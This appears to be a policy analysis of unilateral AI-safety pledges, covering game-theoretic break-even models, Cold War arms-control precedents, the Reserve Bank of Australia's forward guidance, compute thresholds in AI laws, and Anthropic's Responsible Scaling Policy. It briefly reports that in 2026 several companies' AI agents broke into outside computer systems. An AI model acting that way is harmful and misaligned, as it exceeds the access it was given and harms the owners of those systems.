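The simplest way to exploit a pledge is to accept the benefit and give nothing in return. In August 1985 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, halted nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, saying it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable. It didn't need a plan to exploit the pause, because it could continue the tests it already wanted. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

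A rival can also stay just below a published line. Schelling described a child who is told not to go in the water and sits on the bank with his feet in it, since he isn't yet "in". In October 2022 the US government restricted exports to China of AI chips that exceeded limits on computing power and on the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker, soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, whose connections were slow enough to comply. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s. The government tightened the rule in October 2023.

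A company's pledge can fail in the same way as the export limit. Suppose a company promises to hold back its next model unless a competitor releases one that scores above 80 on a test of dangerous capabilities. The competitor can release a model that scores 79, or keep a stronger one for its own research. A vaguer promise would be harder to evade but harder to believe, like the American aid plan of 1950, whose terms nobody could check.

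Other rivals behave recklessly because they expect someone to rescue or tolerate them. In Kydland and Prescott's example, people build on a flood plain because they expect the government to put up levees. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) finds a similar problem in a model of two developers who each divide their effort between safety and speed. If the overall danger depends on the sum of both developers' safety work, each has a reason to let the other do it. A company that promises to share all its safety research, or to help contain any competitor's accident, gives competitors less reason to work on safety themselves.

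Sharing safety techniques can still be the right choice when a competitor exploits the pledge. Suppose the published techniques cut a competitor's risk of a serious accident from 10% to 4%, and the competitor then dismisses some of its safety staff, which raises the risk to 7%. Everyone is still safer than before the techniques were published.

### The chance of matching at which a slowdown pays

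Suppose AI developer A is deciding whether to slow down unilaterally to make its models safer. Its rival, B, may be wary of the technology or eager to win. The invented numbers below compare each outcome with the one where both keep racing.

| | A | B, if wary | B, if eager |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both keep racing** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A slows down and B matches it** | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| **A slows down and B speeds up** | −4 | 3 | 7 |

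A wary B matches the slowdown (5 against 3) and an eager B speeds up (7 against 2). If A thinks B will match with probability *p*, slowing down is worth

6*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 4

so A breaks even when *p* is 0.4. In general, the break-even probability is the harm from an unmatched slowdown divided by the sum of that harm and the gain from a matched one. If an eager rival could do 14 worth of damage instead of 4, A would need *p* to be above 0.7.

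This assumes that B will go on racing if A makes no pledge. But B might slow down anyway, perhaps after an accident, and A could then join in and get 6 without risking the loss of 4. If the chance of that is *r*, waiting is worth 6*r*, and the pledge is better only if *p* is above 0.4 + 0.6*r*. With *r* at 0.2, *p* has to be above 0.52. If the pledge has no effect on B, *p* and *r* are equal and A should wait, however likely B is to slow down.

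So to judge how a past pledge affected a rival, one has to ask what the rival would have done without it, as well as whether the rival matched or betrayed it.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

In March 1958, having just finished a series of nuclear tests, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing but reserved the right to resume if the Western powers carried on. They did, and the Soviet Union resumed testing that autumn. Meanwhile, President Eisenhower had offered to suspend American tests for a year from October 31, when talks on a treaty would begin. After two more Soviet explosions in early November, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped.

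The talks dragged on without a treaty, and no country had the right to inspect another. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing and would give notice before it did, but it still held back. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would start testing again, and on September 1 it exploded a bomb. It set off dozens more within about two months, including the largest bomb ever exploded, at about 50 megatons. The United States replied with an underground test in mid-September but didn't test in the atmosphere until the following April.

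President Kennedy concluded in March 1962 that the United States should never "offer again an uninspected moratorium" on nuclear tests. He complained that the Soviets had prepared for tests in secret, and that a free society can't keep its best scientists working on an experiment that may never take place.

The Soviets probably wanted to test for reasons other than American restraint. Khrushchev was in the middle of a confrontation over Berlin, and France, an American ally outside the moratorium, had begun testing in 1960. The United States had carried out more than twice as many tests as the Soviet Union before the pause, so Soviet weapons designers had a lot of catching up to do. But the moratorium gave the Soviets more to gain by resuming, because the American test program had run down and theirs was ready.

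The Soviets also matched the pause for nearly three years, and during that time it preserved an American lead. The episode is a rather weak case against unilateral pledges, since both sides had made their restraint conditional. Kennedy's complaint was about the lack of inspection, and he still signed the partial test ban treaty of 1963.

### Biological weapons after 1969

President Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was closer to a unilateral pledge. In November 1969 he announced that the United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defense, without waiting for other countries. An international convention banning the weapons followed in 1972, but it had no inspection system.

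The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly and greatly expanded its own program. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian organization, and at its height the whole program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992.

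The Soviet program dated back to the 1920s and had continued while the Americans had one too, so this is a less clear case of a rival exploiting a pledge than it looks. The program expanded in the 1970s in good part because scientists wanted money to catch up with Western molecular biology. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who later defected, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon and assumed the Americans had just hidden their program better. The former American diplomat Raymond Garthoff has suggested that an American deception operation encouraged this belief. If Alibek is right, the Soviets thought they were keeping up with a competitor, and Nixon's pledge failed because they could see nothing to back it up.

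The United States also lost little militarily. Nixon's advisers considered germ weapons unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear weapons, and they worried that an American program would encourage poorer countries to build them. If an unmatched pledge had left A only 0.5 worse off in the earlier example, the pledge would have been worth making with any chance of matching above 8%. The Soviet program still endangered everyone, but American anthrax bombs probably wouldn't have prevented it.

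### The cuts of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons from bases abroad and destroy them, and would take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He called on the Soviet Union to do the same but didn't wait for an answer. Eight days later, Gorbachev announced closely matching measures and a one-year halt to nuclear tests. By May 1992, the tactical warheads stationed in other former Soviet republics were back in Russia. The treaty on long-range weapons that the two countries signed in July 1991 had taken nine years to negotiate.

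Gorbachev's reply was so quick and so similar that Bush's announcement must have shaped it. But Gorbachev also had strong reasons to want these weapons back. Hard-liners had tried to overthrow him in August, several republics were breaking away, and thousands of small warheads were scattered across a collapsing state. The Soviet army had already begun moving some of them out of troubled regions. The Warsaw Pact, the alliance these weapons were meant to defend, had dissolved in July. Gorbachev would probably have made some of these cuts without Bush's offer, but more slowly and with more trouble persuading his generals to accept them.

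Even here, the two sides did not match each other perfectly. Neither could inspect the other's cuts, American officials later doubted that Russia had completed its share, and Russia kept far more tactical weapons than the United States did.

These few famous cases aren't enough to estimate *p*, but they suggest looking at what the rival would gain by not matching. Gorbachev would have gained very little in 1991 by keeping nuclear artillery in Ukraine, while Khrushchev gained a great deal from testing in 1961. An AI developer that stays ahead while its competitors slow down can expect customers, investment and perhaps military power, so its position is much closer to Khrushchev's.

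### Slowing down by no more than one's lead

In September 2026, after several companies' AI agents had broken into outside computer systems, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. The only step Amodei committed Anthropic to taking on its own was giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Limits on speed would depend on agreements between companies, and later between governments.

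He also said there was a limit to how far democracies could slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, quotes him as saying that pacing "will be limited by the lead that U.S. companies have" over authoritarian states, chiefly China. If American companies slowed down by more than that lead, he argued, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

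A single American company also has to consider its lead over other American companies. Suppose it is two months ahead of its nearest American competitor and seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer. If it stops alone for three months, the American competitor overtakes it. If all the American companies stop together, they can wait nearly seven months before the Chinese developer catches up. But being overtaken by another American company is mainly a commercial loss. It makes the world less safe only if that company is more careless, or if the first one was using its lead to raise standards.

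Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's safety framework in early 2026, thinks a lone company would gain little by stopping. He argues that some developers not far behind the leaders would treat a unilateral pause or slowdown as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side is tempted to take advantage of the other but both prefer joint restraint to a race. Even the eager B in the table prefers a joint slowdown (2) to racing (0), but Karnofsky seems to have in mind companies that do not share that preference.

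He didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check his claim, and he works for a firm that benefits if people accept it. But the claim is plausible, because OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon is the sort of behavior he predicts, even if OpenAI had other reasons for it.

### How long is a lead?

A limit based on one's lead is useful only if one can measure that lead. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind American ones, which is a wide range. If the lead is equally likely to be three months or nine, it averages six months, but a five-month slowdown would still have an even chance of using it all up.

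The answer also depends on what one measures. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead is supposed to be in and how a slightly better model would produce military domination. Andrew Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that China seems to be running a different race, to spread cheap, adequate models as widely as possible. An American slowdown at the frontier might do little to help China in that race.

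Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the usual measure, America's research lead, greatly understates how much the country could slow down without falling behind. That lead is only a few months, but he estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. He finds that one leading American company has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. On those figures, the American company could cut its research speed by nearly half and still keep up. The margin would be smaller if China pooled its chips in a single project.

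Parrack also points out that a lead is worth little if a rival can steal it. If Chinese spies could copy the best American model tomorrow, spending months on security would protect the lead better than using that time to extend it. A six-month American delay might also shorten the lead by less than six months, because a rival that learns partly by imitating American models would have less to imitate.

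A more precise estimate of the lead might not make the race safer. In Emery and colleagues' model, developers who learn that they are far apart compete less, while those who learn that they are close cut corners on safety. Making capabilities public does more harm than good if even a tiny lead almost guarantees a win, but usually does more good than harm if luck plays a larger part. A company that announces how long it can wait also gives its competitors a clue about how close the race is.

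A lead also doesn't automatically recover after a delay. A company with a six-month lead could delay its next model by six weeks and still be well ahead. If it delayed each of its next four models by six weeks, it would use up 24 weeks, nearly the whole lead.

### Can restraint change what others do?

So far this section has treated the rival's preferences as fixed. Supporters of unilateral restraint hope to change them by alarming governments or setting a standard that other companies feel they have to meet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how setting a standard has worked in recruiting. When someone joins Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he says, other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

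He also notes that after Anthropic committed itself to outside evaluators, a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry. Anthropic's example may have helped, though the summer's break-ins had already given the government other reasons to recommend them. Competitors also give up fairly little by accepting outside evaluators. Setting an example seems likely to work much less well for a slowdown, because each competitor can gain customers by not following.

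Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, sees a drawback to leading by example. A company at the frontier has more influence over standards, but staying there also encourages others to race toward superintelligence. He thinks the influence isn't worth this if the leader's own standards are too low, as he believes Anthropic's are.

A pause might alarm a government more than another essay would, because a company that gives up a billion dollars in revenue is harder to accuse of hype. Karnofsky accepts that pausing to sound the alarm could someday be the best choice, but he expects a long period in which companies can no longer show that their models are safe and nobody can show that they are dangerous. A company that paused then might only seem to be raising a false alarm.

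The reaction in September 2026 offers evidence for both sides. Berkowitz reports that legislators were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI. They did so after warnings and accidents, but before any large slowdown. But in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, David Sacks, a senior adviser to President Trump, said of the fears, "I think this is becoming a panic". An official who holds that view may consider a company's pause part of the panic.

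Foreign governments may be even harder to persuade. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*, China called the proposals a "Cold War tactic". That suspicion is understandable, because four months earlier Anthropic's *2028* (2026) had argued that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. A rival that thinks the pledge is a trick has no reason to match it, as with Nixon's renunciation.

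### Sacks's challenge

Within a day of Amodei's essay, the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the chairman of Google DeepMind had endorsed a slower pace. Sacks replied that their companies were at the frontier, so they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that he told them to stop asking for two things in return: an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and a government approval process that would take precedence over product liability. He wrote that failing to slow down on their own, without waiting for government, would show that they had only made "another bid for regulatory capture".

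This test of sincerity is too strict. Developer A in the table would much prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but it will still refuse to go first if it thinks the chance of being matched is 0.3. In *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, Huamani and Chan (2026) note that the companies could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, a White House worried about China and planned share offerings all discourage them from doing so. Amodei says that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support. If so, Sacks was asking each company to take the risk on its own.

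But he had found a real weakness in the companies' position. Any of them can say, without giving anything up, that it would slow down if the others did. Suppose two developers are both wary, but each thinks there is only a 30% chance that the other is. Neither slows down first, and each takes the other's hesitation as a sign that its doubts were right. Outsiders cannot distinguish them from two eager developers making excuses.

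A company can partly answer the challenge by taking steps that won't set it back too far if nobody matches them. At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling this "very substantial" in an industry where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic used the time partly to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Those repairs are useful whatever its competitors do, so the delay may have hurt the company less than the table's −4 suggests. Parrack makes a similar point about OpenAI, which lost weeks or months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release that a steadier pace might have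 avoided.

Anthropic also said that for the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model in research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this wait absurdly short. He supposes there might be six more generations of models before the critical point, so the waiting periods would total 84 days.

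The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei recommends a delay of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has accepted 14 days on its own, about a fifth of that. Some of the gap may be caution about a new idea, since Amodei calls the 14 days an experiment and says the period may grow. The rest probably reflects how much delay Anthropic thinks it can accept while its competitors remain free to accept none.

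## Pledges built on forecasts that prove wrong

Anthropic can lengthen its 14-day wait if the wait proves useful, or drop it if it doesn't. A binding pledge to wait 90 days after every new model would have committed the company before it knew whether waiting was useful. So a pledge can backfire even if no rival exploits it, because whoever makes it has to guess what will still be worth doing when it has to be kept.

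### The price of deciding before the news

Option value is the expected gain from delaying an irreversible choice until more is known. Two papers from 1974 showed how to calculate it. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when to develop wild land if nobody yet knows how much people will value it undeveloped. They found that people who weigh average benefits against average costs, and ignore what they may learn later, will make irreversible choices too often. Claude Henry reached a similar result in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*.

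Suppose a government is thinking of flooding a valley for a dam. There is a 60% chance that the valley is ordinary, in which case the dam is worth 60, and a 40% chance that it contains something irreplaceable, in which case the dam does a net harm of 40. Building now is worth 0.6 × 60 − 0.4 × 40 = 20 on average. A survey will show within a year whether the valley is ordinary, and a year's delay would reduce the dam's value by only 10. If the government waits and builds only if the valley is ordinary, it can expect 0.6 × 50 = 30. Waiting is better as long as the delay reduces the dam's value by less than about 27.

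The case for waiting holds even if the government doesn't dislike risk, but only if news arrives in time and could change the decision. If the dam were still worth 5 in the bad case, the government would build it whatever the survey found, and waiting would only delay it.

Option value, the benefit of keeping choices open, can be a reason to pause AI development without pledging to do so. Once a company has published a model that anyone can download, nobody can recall the copies, so holding the model back preserves the choice of whether to release it. A binding pledge to hold it back would prevent the company from releasing the model even if it turned out to be safe.

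### When freedom is worth less than it looks

The government in the dam example reads the survey and does the right thing, whereas Ulysses would have done the wrong thing on hearing the Sirens. Manuel Amador, Iván Werning and George-Marios Angeletos put both problems into one model in *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (2006). In the model, a person has to decide how much to spend now and how much to save. She expects to learn something about her needs before she decides, so she values her freedom, but she also expects to be tempted to overspend.

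A rule allowing her to spend more only when she really needs to wouldn't help, because nobody else can check her needs and she would claim the exception whenever she was tempted. The three economists prove that the best arrangement always includes a minimum level of saving, and they work out the conditions under which it needs nothing else.

For example, suppose she earns 100 and ought to spend 50 normally and 70 when she is ill, but temptation adds 15 to either figure. If she has to save at least 30, she spends the right amount when ill but 65 when well. Raising the minimum to 45 cuts her normal spending to 55 but leaves her 15 short when she is ill. A stricter rule protects her better against temptation but does more harm in a real emergency.

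AI companies have much the same problem, because outsiders can't easily check their reasons for dropping a pause.

### Putting the two together

Suppose a company is deciding whether to pledge now that it will pause if its models reach a certain level of ability. Let *p* be the chance that a pause will be the right choice when that happens. If the company hasn't bound itself, it will wrongly carry on in a share *b* of those cases, at a loss of *L*. If it has bound itself, it will pause even when there is no need to, at a cost of *M*. Its expected loss is *pbL* if it stays free and (1 − *p*)*M* if it binds itself, so binding is better when

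*pbL* > (1 − *p*)*M*

The table takes *b* as 0.5, *L* as 100 and *M* as 40.

| Chance that a pause is right (*p*) | Expected loss if free | Expected loss if bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 30 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 24 |
| 0.3 | 15 | 28 |

The break-even value of *p* is *M*/(*bL* + *M*), or about 0.44 here, and it depends heavily on *b*. A company that would wrongly carry on only one time in ten should bind itself only if *p* is above 0.8, but one that would always wrongly carry on should bind itself if *p* is above 0.29. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree about a pledge if one trusts the company's later judgment more.

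The risk of a bad forecast isn't in itself a reason to avoid pledges, because a bad forecast can also lead a company to stay free when pledging would have been better. If a company pledges because it thinks *p* is 0.6 when it is really 0.3, its expected loss is 28, compared with 15 if it had stayed free. If it stays free because it thinks *p* is 0.3 when it is really 0.6, its expected loss is 30, compared with 16 if it had pledged.

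It is a better reason to limit how long they last. A pledge describes the danger as its authors understand it when they write it, and that description goes out of date. If *p* is 0.6 in the first year and falls by 0.1 each year after that, the pledge is worth having for two years and does more harm than good in the third. (An escape clause would change the calculation again.)

With a large enough *L*, almost any pledge passes. If *L* is 10,000 instead of 100, the break-even chance is below 1%. But *L* should include only the harm that this company's pause would prevent. If a competitor would release an equally dangerous model a month later, the pause may prevent only a small part of the total harm.

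It is also hard to learn *p* from experience. If a company pauses, fixes a dangerous flaw and then releases the model without incident, outsiders may conclude that the pause was unnecessary.

### "Until 2024 at the earliest"

In March 2020, as the pandemic shut down much of the Australian economy, the Reserve Bank of Australia cut its cash rate, the short-term interest rate it controls, to 0.25%. The Bank had almost no room to go lower, but it could still make longer loans cheaper by convincing people that the rate would stay low. According to its *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance*, the Bank's Board announced that it would not raise the rate until it was confident that inflation would stay between 2% and 3%. It also set a target of about 0.25% for the interest rate, or yield, on three-year government bonds, and stood ready to buy bonds to keep it there. That day the yield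 fell from 0.58% to 0.34%.

As in Kydland and Prescott's work, the benefit came through people's expectations. The Bank had good reason to sound firm, because a central bank that says rates will stay low can be tempted to raise them as soon as the economy recovers, and if lenders expect that, they will charge more from the start.

It became firmer over the following year. In November 2020 the Board cut the cash rate to 0.1% and said it did not expect to raise it for at least three years. In February 2021 it said it did not expect the conditions for a rise to be met "until 2024 at the earliest". These statements combined a promise about inflation with a forecast about the date. When a journalist asked that month whether the pledge was too good to be true, Governor Philip Lowe replied, "I haven't pledged anything."

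The economy recovered faster than the Bank expected. In late October 2021, after a high inflation figure, the yield on the April 2024 bond rose well above the Bank's target. The Bank stopped defending the target and dropped it on November 2, though its main forecast still showed no rise in the cash rate before 2024. Then Russia invaded Ukraine and energy prices jumped. On May 3, 2022, the Board raised the cash rate to 0.35%, 20 months before 2024 began. By December the rate was 3.1%, which added roughly A$15,000 a year to the interest on a A$500,000 variable-rate mortgage.

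### What the Bank thought it had got wrong

The Reserve Bank of Australia published a review of its bond yield target in June 2022 and one of its guidance that November. The first, *Review of the Yield Target*, accepts that the Board paid too little attention to the chance that the economy would do well. The Board had reasoned that it would have few tools left if the economy did badly, but could simply adjust its policy if the economy did well. This reasoning depended on the Board being free to adjust, but the guidance reduced that freedom, and by 2021 the Board could no longer adjust without appearing to break its word.

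The Bank found that people remembered the date in its guidance and forgot the conditions. The Board had considered saying more about how uncertain the outlook was, but worried that this would "muddy" the message and weaken the policy. The tradeoff was real, because the guidance lowered borrowing costs only to the extent that people relied on it. The bond target made the tradeoff harder. If the Bank had stopped mentioning 2024, investors would have doubted that it could hold down the yield on a bond that matured in April of that year.

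The pledge's conditions also caused trouble. To explain what would keep inflation in its target range, Lowe said in March 2021 that wages would probably have to grow by more than 3% a year. Many commentators took this as a second target. When the Board raised rates, the official wage index was still growing more slowly than that, and the Board relied partly on reports from businesses. The Reserve Bank of Australia later concluded that it would have done better to tie its promise to inflation alone and leave out the things that drive it.

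The Bank admitted "considerable reputational damage". The New Daily's *RBA moves to regain public trust after interest rates advice damages reputation* (2022) quotes a former Bank economist calling the November review a "mea culpa". Lowe apologized to borrowers that month, and the government replaced him when his term ended in 2023. According to CEDA's *The curious case of RBA forward guidance* (2022), the episode strengthened calls for an outside inquiry. The RBA Review (2023) was the first independent and comprehensive inquiry since the 1990s, though it covered much more than the guidance. Defending the bond target also cost money, as Banking Day's *The year in review* notes.

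The Bank still thinks its guidance was worthwhile early in the pandemic and hasn't ruled out doing something similar in another crisis. The claim is plausible, because the March 2020 statement gave no date and unemployment might have gone far above 10%. But the Bank was judging its own work, and it can't separate the guidance's effect from that of the other measures it announced on the same day. The more avoidable mistake was to name a year and keep repeating it after the worst danger had passed.

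Other central banks also forecast badly. In February 2022, Sweden's central bank still expected to first raise rates in 2024, but it raised them in April 2022. New Zealand's promised in March 2020 to hold its rate for at least a year, and it did. It had chosen a much easier period to forecast, so it wasn't necessarily better at forecasting.

### Computing power as a stand-in for danger

The Reserve Bank tied its promise partly to wages, which drive inflation, and several AI laws do something similar. They apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, measured as the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Legislators chose this measure because more compute has generally produced more capable models, and because developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, when they usually can't yet know how dangerous the model will be.

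| Law | Threshold (operations) | What counts | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | 10²⁵ | All work to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic data | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the member states object |
| **California's SB 53** | 10²⁶ | The original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |
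| **New York's RAISE Act** | 10²⁶ | Much the same as in California, after amendments in 2026 | Normally the legislature |

The method of counting can decide whether a law applies. Suppose a company uses 6 × 10²⁵ operations for a model's initial training run, 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning, and 2 × 10²⁵ to generate training data with an older model. California's definition doesn't mention generating data, so the total there is probably 9 × 10²⁵, just under the state's threshold of 10²⁶. The European method includes it, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, above that threshold.

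### What the thresholds assumed

When European negotiators settled on a training threshold of 10²⁵ operations in December 2023, only OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models had passed it. The 10²⁶ figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, when no known model had reached that level. Supporters of SB 53, quoted in a California Legislature bill analysis, took the 10²⁶ figure to mean companies "spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on training.

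In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, partly because he thought that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same training compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defended such thresholds as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look, and urged regulators to update them and combine them with other measures.

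In 2025 forecasters mostly expected the thresholds to catch more and more models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected 10 models above 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Kumar and Manning estimated that 103 to 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. A legislator who read these forecasts would have worried about burdening companies nowhere near the frontier.

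Then, in December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that people often overestimate how much compute the company uses. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that had advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations, and many took far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), where his colleague Jared Kaplan explains that better algorithms have driven much of the recent progress, so a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations on one model. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, but much of it goes into experiments, which the legal definitions don't count.

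McCandlish said "most", which leaves room for exceptions. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that McCandlish's figure includes reinforcement learning, so it seems close to what California counts. But in a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still be above California's threshold. If one is, Anthropic counts as a frontier developer under SB 53 and has to publish a safety framework. Its smaller models would still be exempt from the duties that apply to each frontier model, such as publishing a report on it before release, though many of them are probably above the European threshold.

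McCandlish's statement also helps Anthropic's case, because the company had been asking for a lower threshold since June. That is no reason to doubt the figure, but regulators had to learn it from a social media post. Anyone in Australia could see inflation exceed the Reserve Bank's forecast, whereas a company whose model falls below a compute threshold usually has no duty to disclose by how much.

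### How fast a threshold ages

Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, which is close to some estimates for language models up to 2023. An ability that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take about 4 × 10²⁴ in 2026, below even the European threshold. To keep covering the same ability, legislators would have to divide the threshold by three every year.

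But if lawmakers want to cover only the few most advanced developers, they may have to raise the compute threshold as more companies can afford large training runs. A fixed threshold can't keep singling out those developers while also covering every model with a dangerous capability. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest training run to date, which would catch a fairly steady number of models each year. That would suit a law aimed at the leading developers, but not one about biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make such a weapon is no safer once better models exist.

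Anthropic proposes cutting the compute threshold to 10²⁵ FLOP but applying it only to developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a tenfold cut offsets about two years of progress. Anthropic seems to expect the new threshold to become outdated, since it also wants a review at least once a year and an eventual move to measuring capabilities directly.

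Other measures can become outdated just as quickly. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. According to figures that 机器之心 gives, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on an index of general capability, against o3's 149. A limit set between their losses would have blocked the weaker model and let the stronger one through.

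*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) shows that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Suppose a company had agreed at the start of 2026 to stop for new safety checks once its loss had fallen by another 0.05. It would have had more than two years to prepare on the old trend, but only about four months on the new one.

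### Who may correct the number

The European Commission has the most freedom to respond. It can amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and it can apply the stricter rules to an individual model below the threshold. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that the stricter rules shouldn't apply.

California's legislators considered giving officials a similar power and decided against it. The *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed, would have let a state agency reset the thresholds by regulation. An early version of SB 53 let the attorney general adjust which developers it covered. A California Assembly committee analysis lists the removal of that power among the changes made to satisfy opponents, along with the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold. The Department of Technology must still advise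 legislators, from 2027, on redefining the law's scope, according to a California Legislature analysis.

The European arrangement seems better suited to a technology that changes this fast, because the Commission can update the threshold without reopening the whole law, and elected bodies can still stop it. A threshold that officials can't change does have some merit, because a regulator free to adjust it might raise it under pressure from a large employer or lower it to punish a company it disliked. The formula's *b* stands for this risk. But legislators face lobbying too, and they are slower.

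How much a wrong threshold matters also depends on what the law requires. If covered companies only have to publish documents and report accidents, the burden of covering a model needlessly might be 2 instead of 40. With *b* at 0.5 and *L* at 100, covering a model is worthwhile if there is even a 4% chance that it is dangerous enough to need the rules. A law that forces companies to stop training therefore needs a much more accurate threshold than a reporting law, which can use a low, crude one.

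SB 53 is mostly a reporting law, and its supporters meant it to gather evidence for stricter rules later. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says that Anthropic and other safety advocates favored such measures because they would "preserve optionality" while the risks were unclear. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the dilemma: acting early can entrench ineffective rules, and acting late can leave people unprotected. Waiting for evidence was reasonable, but its value depended on getting that evidence. If many of the models that advance the frontier are trained with less than 10²⁶ operations, the law leaves out some of the models that legislators most need to hear about.

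California may not keep the arrangement for long. On November 18, 2026, two weeks before McCandlish's statement, the state published recommendations for baseline standards that would apply to all AI companies and for independent testing throughout a model's development. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also lists a power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. These measures would burden companies much more than publishing a report does, so if legislators adopt them, which models they cover will matter much more.

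## Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 to 2026

California, New York and the European Union now require large AI developers to publish a safety framework. Anthropic wrote the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In it, the company pledged to stop making its models more powerful if it couldn't also make them safe enough. Anthropic withdrew the pledge in February 2026, having never paused under it.

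The policy was made up of if-then commitments. If a model could do some dangerous thing, Anthropic had to pause training or delay the model's release until certain safeguards were in place. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 was for the models of 2023. ASL-3 was for models that could, for example, substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and it required stronger protection against both misuse and theft. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because models that would need them were still several generations away.

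Version 1.0 had one narrow exception, which Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI. Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent and AI could help prevent it. Version 2.0 made the exception much broader by allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any other developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to act.

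An ordinary competitor could meet that description, so from October 2024 Anthropic's pledge was conditional. But the condition was in a footnote, and many people still believed that Anthropic would pause whatever its rivals did.

The table lists the main changes, mostly from the public record that Anthropic keeps of them. Another version followed in July 2026.

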